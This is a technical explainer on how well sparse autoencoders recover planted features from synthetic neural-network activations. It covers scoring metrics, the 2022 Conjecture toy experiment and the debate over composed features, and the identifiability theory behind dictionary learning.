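# How well sparse autoencoders recover known features from activations

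## What it means to recover a known feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept the larger network uses, such as French text or legal terminology. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled the method to 16 million directions, using activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

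Researchers can't check whether the 16 million directions an autoencoder learned from GPT-4's activations match the concepts GPT-4 uses, because no one has a list of those concepts. They can instead choose a set of features, build artificial activations from them, train an autoencoder on those activations, and count how many of the features it recovers. Results so far range from almost none to nearly all, partly because studies differ in what they count as recovery.

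### Features as directions

An activation is the vector of numbers a network holds at one layer for one input position, which in a language model means one word or piece of a word. In the small open model Pythia-70M, the vector has 512 entries. A single entry seems rarely to track a single concept in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) instead gives every feature, meaning some property of the input, its own direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Only the summing is linear, and detecting a feature, such as whether a text is in French, can take any amount of nonlinear computation.

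A space with 512 dimensions has room for 512 directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes a classical bound showing that among d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine of √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) or more, ignoring sign. For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the bound is about 0.1.

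When feature directions overlap, they interfere, so a reading along one direction also picks up other active features. Shi and colleagues work through a small example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly, so three features fit into two dimensions. But if all three are active with equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is the same zero vector that appears when nothing is active, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

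Superposition only works when few features are active at once. The average number active per input is called L0, and "sparse" means that L0 is small compared with the number of features. Recovery also depends on how the features are read out. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a million concepts of which 100 are active at a time. A suitable nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical language model layer has 4,096, so a feature can be present as a direction in the activation even when no linear formula can read it off cleanly.

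### Building activations from planted features

Most of the controlled experiments use some version of one recipe, the generative model:

x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the artificial activation, the d's are the planted features, the c's are their strengths on this input (together called the code), and b is a constant offset, or bias. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) explains each step.

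1. For each feature, draw a list of independent normal random numbers, one per dimension, and divide by the length of the resulting vector. This gives a random direction of length 1. In D dimensions two such directions typically have a cosine of around 1/√D, so 0.1 in 100 dimensions.
2. For each input, switch every feature on or off at random. Feature i comes on with its own probability pᵢ, and in the simplest version the features ignore each other.
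3. Give every active feature a strength, drawn from a normal distribution with negative values cut to zero. Inactive features get a strength of zero.
4. Add everything up, including the bias.

The expected L0 is the sum of the features' probabilities of being active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. In their simpler setting, each feature had a probability of 0.00625, which gives an average of 20 active features per input. They left out the bias and drew feature strengths from a log-normal distribution.

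Other groups vary the recipe, and some seemingly small changes matter. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, activated three features out of 16 on each input and allowed negative strengths. When strengths can be negative, a direction and its opposite describe the data equally well, so any fair score has to ignore sign. The fixed number of active features per input also matches what one popular kind of autoencoder assumes.

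### The autoencoder and its four activation rules

The autoencoder sees only the x's. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of coefficients, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients back into an activation:

f = σ(E(x − β) + e)

x̂ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + β

The entries of f are the latents, the autoencoder's hidden units. Each latent has a learned direction w, called its atom, and the atoms together form the dictionary. E is a learned matrix, β and e are learned biases, and σ is an activation rule that leaves most latents at zero. Ideally, the atoms are the planted features and f is the planted code. The encoder predicts the code in one pass, using the same weights for every activation, instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each one. This is called amortised inference.

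Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², usually with a term that rewards sparsity and sometimes with an auxiliary term to revive dead latents, which have stopped firing. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. The objective does not include the planted features. Researchers usually report the reconstruction error as explained variance, which is one minus the average squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean.

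Most papers use one of four activation rules. The oldest combines a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the coefficients. The penalty pushes small coefficients to zero, but it also shrinks the others. Suppose one feature is active with strength c and the autoencoder has the right atom for it, with coefficient f. Minimising (c − f)² + λf gives f = c − λ/2, so the coefficient is too small. The autoencoder could also reduce the penalty by using longer atoms with smaller coefficients, so researchers fix the atoms at length 1.

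TopK, the rule Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the k largest values for each input and zeroes the rest. This removes the sparsity penalty and the shrinkage it causes, and lets the experimenter set L0 directly. But every input gets k latents, even if it contains little to describe. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this constraint by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs. In one of their trained autoencoders, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replaced this batch-wide selection with a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest value kept in each of several batches.

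JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero. Training penalizes the number of active latents, called L0. Because a count has no useful gradient, training uses an approximate one. The experimenter can't set L0 directly and has to find the penalty strength that produces the desired L0 by trial. Other designs include Matryoshka and matching-pursuit autoencoders, but most are variations on the same scheme.

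### Scoring the dictionary

Dictionary recovery is how closely the learned atoms match the planted directions. The simplest score uses each planted feature's highest cosine similarity with any atom. Korznikov and colleagues took this score from an early test of sparse autoencoders, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. A replication of that work, *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, calls it mean maximum cosine similarity, or MMCS.

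A mean cosine of 0.71 over 100 features could come from 71 perfect matches and 29 complete misses, or from 100 poor matches of about 0.71 each. To tell such cases apart, researchers also count the share of features whose best cosine passes a cut-off, commonly 0.8 or 0.9. These cut-offs are less strict than they sound, because a cosine of 0.8 allows an angle of up to 37 degrees, and 0.9 allows up to 26.

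The papers also tend to understate how much chance affects these scores. Among 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the best match for a typical planted feature has a cosine of about 0.34. The score expected by chance is far higher in few dimensions. Song and colleagues planted their 16 features in eight dimensions and reported an average of 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. By a rough estimate, 16 random atoms would score near 0.6 on the same measure, so the 0.63 is poor evidence that the standard autoencoder learned any of the features.

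Another weakness of best-cosine scoring is that one atom can count as the best match for several features. One-to-one matching prevents this. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, pairs atoms with features to maximize the total cosine without using any atom or feature twice. Song and colleagues then average the absolute cosine over the pairs, whose number equals the size of the smaller dictionary.

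A two-feature example shows how these scores behave. Let the planted features be d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and suppose training produces a single atom halfway between them, w = (1, 1)/√2. Its cosine with each feature is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Best-cosine scoring therefore gives both features 0.71, and with a cut-off of 0.8, neither counts as found. One-to-one matching pairs the atom with only one feature. Because the score is averaged over matched pairs, it is again 0.71, and the unmatched feature is left out. The score can therefore hide missed features when the learned dictionary is smaller than the planted one.

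Suppose both features are active together on 45% of inputs, each is active alone on 2.5%, and neither is active on the other half. When both are active, x = (1, 1), which the atom reproduces exactly. When only one is active, for example x = (1, 0), the closest this atom can get is (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5. The average error is 0.025 against a total variance of about 0.5, so explained variance is 95% even though the autoencoder has found neither feature. If the two features instead fire independently, each on 10% of inputs, the same atom explains only 50%. A blended atom therefore adds little reconstruction error when the features nearly always appear together, and much more when they often appear apart.

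With thousands of features, a large gap between reconstruction and recovery can appear without any such correlation. In the setting with 20 independent features per input, Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder that explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 planted features had an atom with cosine similarity above 0.8. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading atoms densely through the space, but would reveal no structure.

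Some real models have massive activations, a few enormous values that can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a dictionary could explain 99.96% of the total variance on such a model while missing 33% of the variance in all the other directions, where most of the content presumably lies.

### Scoring the codes

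Code recovery measures whether the latents take the right values on the right inputs. With planted data, the experimenter knows the true strength of every feature on every input, so they can pair latents with features, compute the correlation between each latent's value and its feature's true strength, and average over the pairs. Correlation ignores overall scale, so a latent whose value is always half the true strength still has a correlation of 1.

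A coarser approach treats the latent as a yes-or-no detector. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was active, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fired. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute these for every latent against its closest planted feature and average over latents. They also report how many different features the latents cover, since several latents may have the same closest feature.

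A latent can score well as a detector of a feature even when its direction is wrong. In the correlated version of the example, the halfway latent fires on 50% of inputs, including all of the 47.5% where the first feature is active. Its precision is therefore 95%, its recall 100% and its F1 0.97, even though its atom is 45 degrees from the feature's direction. When the features are independent, precision drops to 53% and F1 to 0.69.

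The opposite failure, in which an atom has the correct direction but fires on the wrong inputs, comes from interference between features. Suppose an atom equals d₁ exactly and the encoder also reads along d₁. Another planted feature, d₃, has a cosine of 0.3 with d₁. When d₃ is active alone with strength 5, the reading along d₁ is 1.5. When d₁ is active alone with strength 1, the reading is 1. Any threshold low enough to detect d₁ in the second case also produces a false alarm in the first. The encoder can avoid interference from one such neighbour by reading along a slightly tilted direction, which is a reason to let its weights differ from the atoms, but it cannot do this for thousands of them in a few hundred dimensions.

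In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted 3,072 features in 768 dimensions. A ReLU autoencoder recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.983 between matched directions, but the correlation between its codes and the true ones was 0.833. When they kept the dictionary fixed and recomputed the codes by optimisation, the correlation rose to 0.975, so most of the error in the codes came from the encoder.

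Much of this literature reports a mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a term from independent component analysis, an older family of methods for separating mixed signals. The term is used for more than one kind of recovery. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, use it for both the codes and the dictionary.

| Paper | What its "MCC" compares | How |
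|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Learned atoms with planted directions, or two learned dictionaries with each other | Absolute cosine |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Learned atoms with planted directions | Absolute cosine |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Codes with true codes, and also atoms with planted directions | Pearson correlation |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Codes with true codes | Correlation |
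| Choi and colleagues | Codes with true codes; the dictionary score is "DCS", decoder cosine similarity | Correlation |

The ReLU autoencoder of Choi and colleagues would thus have an MCC of 0.983 by the convention of Song and colleagues and 0.833 by their own. (Machine learning also abbreviates the Matthews correlation coefficient as MCC, and that is something else again.)

### Why plant features at all

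Researchers also judge autoencoders on real models by asking whether their latents look interpretable or help with some task. But such scores may not depend much on having found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models while holding the atoms, or the encoder weights that determine when each latent fires, at or near random values. These restricted versions scored up to 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single latents track known concepts. With planted features, researchers can compare the learned directions with the true ones.

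These features are known only because the data is synthetic, however, and Elhage and colleagues said of their own toy networks that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly address this by treating success on synthetic data as a minimum requirement. Sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sparse sums of directions. That is true of the artificial activations but may be only roughly true of a language model's, so a method that fails on the artificial ones is unlikely to work on a language model.

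That argument is sound as long as the artificial problem is easier than the real one, but it may be harder in some ways, most obviously because its features are more crowded. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark the figure is about 0.15, which they estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Google's Gemma-2-2B. A failure in the 100-dimensional setting could therefore be partly due to overlap that a wide layer does not have.

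Success on planted features is weaker evidence about real language models than failure is, mainly because the experimenter usually gives the autoencoder a good deal of help. When TopK reached 0.97 in the test by Song and colleagues, it had 16 latents for 16 planted features, and k was set to the true number of active features. Nobody knows either number for a real language model, whose features may also be correlated or nested, unlike features drawn independently at random. Whether the activations contain enough information to determine a single dictionary is a separate question, even with planted data.

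## The 2022 toy experiment and the dispute over composed features

In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at the AI company Conjecture, planted features in artificial activations and trained a simple sparse autoencoder to find them. The autoencoder might have reconstructed the data well using atoms that had little to do with these features, so they were slightly surprised when it recovered nearly all the planted features. The result helped make sparse autoencoders a central method in interpretability. It also started an argument about whether the features an experimenter plants are the ones an autoencoder should find.

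### 512 features in 256 dimensions

The three researchers drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions to serve as features. On average, five features were active per input, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

They also wanted some features to be more common than others, and some to appear together, so they drew 512 correlated numbers from a normal distribution, one per feature, and converted each to its percentile, a number between 0 and 1. They then shrank these numbers exponentially down the list, which made later features rarer, and rescaled them to add up to five. Each feature's number was its probability of turning on, which they decided with a separate random draw for each feature.

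A commenter noticed that this procedure correlates the features' probabilities rather than the features themselves, which are independent once the probabilities are fixed. The Conjecture team agreed. The remaining effect is small. Suppose the procedure draws new probabilities for every input, and the probabilities of two features are perfectly correlated. If each probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2m, both features are active with an average probability of 4m²/3, compared with m² for independent features. Even in this extreme case, the two features appear together only about a third more often than chance, so the experiment barely tested correlated features.

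The autoencoder had a single ReLU encoder layer and atoms of length 1. Its training loss was

(1/256)‖x − x̂‖² + (α/J)(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_J)

where J is the number of latents and α sets the strength of the L1 penalty. The team trained many autoencoders with different values of J and α, and scored each by its mean maximum cosine similarity with the planted features.

With 512 latents, recovery was good when the penalty α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. A weaker penalty left too many latents active, and a stronger one left too few. The number of latents mattered less. Dictionaries from one to eight times the true size recovered almost all the features, and the score fell only slowly as they grew. Chance can't explain the recovery, since 512 random atoms in 256 dimensions would score only about 0.2.

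Larger dictionaries also seemed to need larger values of α, in a suspiciously regular pattern. A commenter correctly guessed that the team had divided the penalty term in the loss by the dictionary size, J, a choice Sharkey later called "pretty silly". The penalty per unit of coefficient was therefore α/J, so doubling J halved it unless α doubled too.

### Guessing the size of the dictionary

Nobody can compute this score for a real network, so the team looked for signs of good recovery that don't require knowing the true features.

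Autoencoders with 512 latents or fewer had almost no dead latents, but dead latents appeared when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. The team selected the largest dictionary, with the strongest penalty, that still had no dead latents. It had 512 latents and an α of 0.177, well inside the range that gave good recovery.

The team also found a sign of high recovery in the losses and called it "loss stickiness". As α increased, the reconstruction error stayed roughly flat over a range of values and then jumped. The L1 term was also flat over a range, and recovery was high where the two ranges overlapped.

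The team also compared learned dictionaries with each other, reasoning that two dictionaries are unlikely to agree unless both have found the planted features. An autoencoder of the right size should find all of these features. One that is too small has to blend features or leave some out, while one that is too large should find them all and have latents left over. A dictionary's agreement with larger dictionaries should therefore peak at the true size, and it did on the toy data.

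This last test assumes that wrong answers differ from run to run. If some wrong dictionary gives a lower loss than the planted one, every run could learn it, and the runs would agree just as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Sharkey, later argued against the belief that autoencoders find a unique and complete list of features in language models.

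The team then tried all three signs on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, and none gave a clear result. Even an autoencoder with 102,400 latents had no dead ones, the losses had no obvious peak, and the agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. Possible reasons included autoencoders that were too small or undertrained, noise in the activations, and toy data with too little superposition. Sharkey later strongly suspected undertraining. He also regretted that the report had tentatively suggested more than 100,000 features, because many people read too much into the number.

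A commenter from Anthropic, where a team was working on the same idea, reported a similar gap. The loss curves had clear bends on synthetic data but none yet on real data. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread said that Sharkey's team had proposed some heuristics for choosing the number of features, "but the answer seems non-obvious".

### Replication and objections

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Logan Riggs and a collaborator rewrote the toy experiment in 2023 and released their version with *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. They reproduced the recovery of planted features, the pattern of dead latents and the agreement between dictionaries, so a bug in the original code is unlikely to explain the results. The replication doesn't show that the method would work on harder data, because it copied the original setup.

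Several commenters thought the toy data were too easy, with far too few features at two per dimension. One argued that real networks probably have much stronger interference between features. In the toy data, when activations are projected onto one planted feature's direction, the other active features add interference with a standard deviation of about 0.08, while an active feature has an average strength of 0.5, so most features stand out clearly. Sharkey's team replied that they had not considered the importance of strong interference, and that it "probably does explain a lot about the mismatch" with the language model.

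*Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides from early 2023, made the test harder. The new toy data had 512 features, eight per dimension, which implies 64 dimensions. A typical feature then has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with its closest neighbour, up from 0.2 in the original data. The feature frequencies also followed a power law instead of an exponential decay. The team compared these data with activations from a tiny language model, which also had 64 dimensions. According to *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, the toy and language-model plots were now much more alike, and the language model's layer very tentatively had between 512 and 1,024 features. But the language model had changed too, so it's hard to say which change made the plots more alike.

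A commenter also asked to see the whole distribution of best cosines, because an average can hide missed features, and the team agreed this would be useful. Riggs and his collaborator looked at that distribution in *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, though on real models they could only compare learned dictionaries with each other.

Commenters also asked why every feature had the same range of strengths, and the team had no principled reason for this choice. Others asked why the team had placed the features by hand instead of letting a small network learn where to put them. The team replied that random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly as far apart as a network could make them, so training one seemed unnecessary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still describe commonly used synthetic experiments as too small and unrealistic to be meaningful.

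A commenter suggested testing the method on data without many features, such as random points in a square, to see whether it would find features that weren't there.

### When two features share an atom

By 2024 the worry had shifted from whether autoencoders could find planted features to whether the L1 penalty rewards them for finding something else. In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024), Demian Till argued that it does. Suppose two perpendicular features are both active with strength 1. An autoencoder with one atom for each feature needs two coefficients of 1, for a total penalty of 2. An autoencoder with an atom halfway between them needs only one coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, so the penalty favours the combined atom whenever the features appear together.

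The autoencoder can keep separate atoms for the inputs where only one feature is present. With a and b standing for the two features, each either 0 or 1, three latents are enough:

ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(a + b − 1)

The first latent is active when only a is present, the second when only b is, and the third when both are, so exactly one fires on any input that contains either feature. But the combination takes up a latent, and Till warned that a rare third feature might then be left without one. He suspected that this was happening in language models, where Anthropic had found separate latents for the word "the" in mathematical prose and in physics writing. The model itself might have one feature for "the" and others for the subject matter.

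Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They used four features in two groups, which can be thought of as two colours (red and blue) and two shapes (square and circle). Every input had one colour and one shape, with all four combinations equally likely. Unlike Conjecture, they had a small network learn the feature directions, by training it to compress the four features into two dimensions and reconstruct them.

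The network represented the members of each group in opposite directions, with the two groups at right angles. On a map, red would point east, blue west, square north and circle south, so a red square would be somewhere in the north-east. The researchers trained autoencoders on these two-dimensional activations, hoping to get one atom pointing in each of those four directions.

In the first data set, the colour and the shape on an input always had the same strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal. The autoencoders mostly learned atoms at or near the diagonals, about 45 degrees from the intended features. Only one of the five runs that the group examined most closely found any intended features. Varying the learning rate and the penalty strength over a factor of 100 didn't fix this.

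In the second data set, the two strengths varied independently, so the activations filled a square. The group expected this to help, but the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly. In a third version, exactly one feature was active on 75% of inputs, so those activations lay on the axes. More autoencoders found the intended features, but still not reliably.

Till had suggested penalising the cosine similarity between atoms, but this didn't help here because four atoms along the diagonals are just as far apart as four along the axes. When the group penalised absolute cosines, some atoms collapsed onto each other and got stuck. An atom lying on top of one neighbour and perpendicular to two others has a total absolute cosine of 1. To reach an empty direction, it has to pass through a position 45 degrees from all three lines, where the total rises to about 2.1.

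### Was it a failure?

One commenter thought the autoencoders had succeeded, because they had found four directions that describe the data and nothing in the training data indicated that the experimenters had a different four in mind. Another argued that the diagonals fit the data better than the intended features. This is hard to dispute for the first data set, where one diagonal atom describes each activation perfectly and no activation lies along an axis. Anders later accepted that the true features of that data set were not the ones the post had claimed.

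That commenter also said that the diagonals were the principal components of both data sets, meaning the directions along which the data vary most. This part is wrong because both data sets have the same variance in every direction, so neither has a preferred set of principal components. The L1 penalty is a better explanation. The table gives the average penalty before multiplying by the penalty strength, assuming perfect reconstruction and features stored at length 1.

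| Data | Intended atoms | Diagonal atoms | What the autoencoders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a pair, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 | Mostly diagonals |
| Always a pair, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 | Almost always diagonals |
| One feature on 75% of inputs, independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 | Sometimes the intended features |

In the first two cases the diagonals have the lower penalty, so an autoencoder that learns them is minimizing its loss. In the third, the intended atoms have the lower penalty, and the autoencoders that missed them probably got stuck during training. Till had raised this possibility in the comments after noticing that many runs on the first data set hadn't found the solution with the lowest loss.

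The second data set is essentially the square of random points that the commenter had suggested to Conjecture. An activation's east–west position there is independent of its north–south position, but its positions along the two diagonals are related, since an activation in the far north-east corner can't also be far along the other diagonal. Independent component analysis, which looks for independent coordinates, would therefore pick the compass axes. So the claim that the data contain no trace of the intended features is too strong, even though the L1 penalty favors the diagonals.

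Anders maintained that learning a different set of directions would be a problem in language models. With only two colours and two shapes, it is easy to recover the original features from the diagonals, but it would be much harder to recover a feature for "the" from hundreds of latents for "the" in particular contexts.

It is unclear how often this happens outside such a small example. Two colours and two shapes make four features and four combinations, so a dictionary of four atoms can hold either set. With ten of each, there would be 20 features and 100 combinations, and Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to find the true features once individual combinations were rare enough. Representing combinations also isn't always sparser. If three of nine colours and three of nine shapes are active at once, separate atoms for colours and shapes would use six active latents, while atoms for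 colour–shape pairs would use nine.

A sparser description can still be the wrong one. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) returns to the example of two colours and two shapes, but considers how the rest of the network uses them. Later layers might process colour and shape separately, or they might respond to red squares as a unit. The activations at this layer could be identical in both cases, so no method based only on those activations can determine which features the network uses. With planted features, the experimenter knows the intended answer, but it is still unclear whether the data determine the features.

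## When the data determine the features

Planted features can be impossible to recover, however well an autoencoder trains, for two reasons. First, an activation may be a sum of a few atoms in more than one way, so even someone who knows the true dictionary can't tell which features were active. Second, when the dictionary is unknown, a different set of directions might describe all the data just as sparsely, and then no one can tell from the data which set was planted.

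Both problems arise because there are more features than dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that with no limit on how many features are active, the dictionary is never unique. For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with codes M⁻¹c gives the same activations as the dictionary D with codes c. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because M⁻¹c usually has far more nonzero entries than c.

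### Telling sparse codes apart

A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. If two different k-sparse codes, c and c′, give the same activation, then Dc = Dc′, so D(c − c′) = 0. The difference c − c′ can be nonzero only where c or c′ is, so it has at most 2k nonzero entries. A dictionary D therefore gives different k-sparse codes different activations exactly when it maps no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, which means that every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent.

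The three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, so they meet the condition only for k = 1. With two active features, d₁ + d₂ gives the same activation as −d₃. If strengths can't be negative, −d₃ is ruled out, and codes with two active features are also unique.

Any 100 directions drawn at random in 100 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active, the code is therefore almost always unique in principle. But there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ possible sets of 20 features to search. Two very different codes can also give nearly the same activation, so a little noise can cause one to be mistaken for the other.

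A practical guarantee needs a margin, which mutual coherence, μ, can provide. This is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. For a vector z with at most s nonzero entries, the squared length of Dz is at least (1 − (s − 1)μ) times the squared length of z. Setting s = 2k shows that codes are unique whenever (2k − 1)μ < 1. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest pair has a cosine of roughly 0.5, so this guarantee covers just one active feature per input. Even the best possible arrangement, with μ near 0.1, would raise the limit only to five. The guarantee is this weak because it treats every pair of atoms as if it had the largest cosine.

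The restricted isometry property looks at whole sets of atoms instead. It comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. A dictionary has the property at sparsity s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s nonzero entries. In other words, D nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. With s = 2k and δ below 1, the difference between two k-sparse codes can't vanish, and it can't shrink much either. If two such codes both reproduce an activation to within an error ε, they differ from each other by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

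Nobody can check this property directly for a large dictionary, because with 4,096 atoms and 40 active features, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms to test. But random directions have it with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds some constant times k ln(m/k), where m is the number of features.

### Counting dimensions

This gives a rule of thumb for when a known dictionary lets a good algorithm recover the codes:

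d ≥ C k ln(m/k)

Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured the constant C. They gave an iterative solver the true dictionary and varied the number of dimensions, using 50 to 200 features with 3 to 10 active. The solver's codes went abruptly from poor to nearly perfect at around C = 2. (Their figure of 920 dimensions for a million concepts takes C = 1. With C = 2 it would be about 1,840.)

The table applies the rule, with C = 2, to data that other groups have used. The papers don't report the numbers of dimensions needed, which are calculated here from the published settings.

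| Data | Active features | Planted features | Dimensions needed | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | 5 | 512 | 46 | 256 |
| Song and colleagues | 3 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 34 | 16,384 | 420 | 768 |
| Choi and colleagues | 60 | 3,072 | 470 | 768 |
| The same, with more features | 60 | 12,288 | 640 | 768 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 20 | 3,200 | 203 | 100 |

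The data of Korznikov and colleagues have only half the dimensions needed. The number of active features varies between inputs, and only about one input in 500 has eight or fewer, the most the rule allows. Even an encoder with a perfect dictionary would probably get most of the codes wrong, so poor codes on these data are weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in particular. The 768-dimensional data sets have more dimensions than needed, so a shortage of dimensions is a much less likely explanation for poor codes there.

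The rule is rough because it extrapolates a constant measured on at most 200 features to more than 16,000, and the theory behind it assumes randomly placed directions. It also applies only to recovering the codes when the dictionary is already known, so satisfying it doesn't mean that an autoencoder will find the right directions. The data of Song and colleagues fall slightly short of the rule, yet their TopK autoencoder still found the planted directions. With only 16 features, a formula meant for large dictionaries isn't a reliable guide.

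### When only one dictionary fits

Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2015) gives the classical conditions under which data determine the feature directions. The codes must be sparse enough that the dictionary maps different codes to different data points, and the data must include enough different supports (a support is the set of features active on one input). Any dictionary that reproduces such data with equally sparse codes is the true one, up to the order and scale of its atoms.

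The geometry is easiest to see when exactly two features are active at a time. Inputs with features 1 and 2 active lie in one plane, and inputs with features 1 and 3 active lie in another. The two planes intersect in a line, which gives the direction of feature 1. If features 1 and 2 always appeared together, the data would determine their shared plane but not the two features' directions within it. The strengths also have to vary, since features 1 and 2 at a fixed ratio would produce only a single line.

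Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give precise conditions under which the data determine the features. Every set of K features must occur as the exact set of active features on some inputs, with strengths varied enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them. They also assume a restricted-isometry-type lower bound on 2K-sparse vectors. Earlier uniqueness results compared the true dictionary only with other dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues show that no dictionary can describe the data exactly with fewer than K active atoms per input, and that any dictionary that describes the data exactly with fewer atoms than the true one must use at least 2K of them on some inputs.

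No real data set could meet the condition on supports, because with 3,200 features and 20 active at once, it would have to contain all 5 × 10⁵¹ combinations. The uniqueness theorem also doesn't apply to some small examples. The dispute over colours and shapes involved four directions in a plane, with two active at once. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the theorem can't determine which set of four was correct.

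Researchers also never know how many features a language model has. Peng and colleagues address this with what they call the recovery principle. Under suitable conditions, a dictionary with too few atoms still approximately recovers some of the true features, starting with the most common, as long as its sparsity is right and its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. For every pair of features, the data must include inputs with one and not the other. (They have a variant for nested features.)

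If the principle applies to real models, features found by a small autoencoder should reappear in larger autoencoders. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the features in the dictionaries of roughly 4,000 atoms had matches in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of data shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method. These results are encouraging, but as with Conjecture's comparison of dictionaries, agreement alone doesn't prove that the features are the true ones.

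Another difficulty is that the uniqueness theorems count active features, while an L1 penalty adds up their strengths. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty must meet, without assuming that the data came from planted features. When one feature is off, the others must range widely enough over their possible values. Two sparse, independent features meet this condition at any angle to each other. A feature that turns on only when another is active can't be part of an optimal dictionary, which is a problem for recovering nested features.

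### Early results for autoencoders

Even when the code is unique, a single encoder pass may not find it. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), the paper that introduced the TopK rule, Makhzani and Frey studied when a linear encoder picks out the right support.

Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1, and the encoder reads along the true atoms. Each active feature gives a reading of at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, because each of the other k − 1 can subtract at most μ. An inactive feature gives a reading of at most kμ. The k largest readings therefore belong to the active features whenever (2k − 1)μ < 1, which is the coherence condition again. The requirement is stricter when the strengths are unequal, because interference from strong features can hide weak ones.

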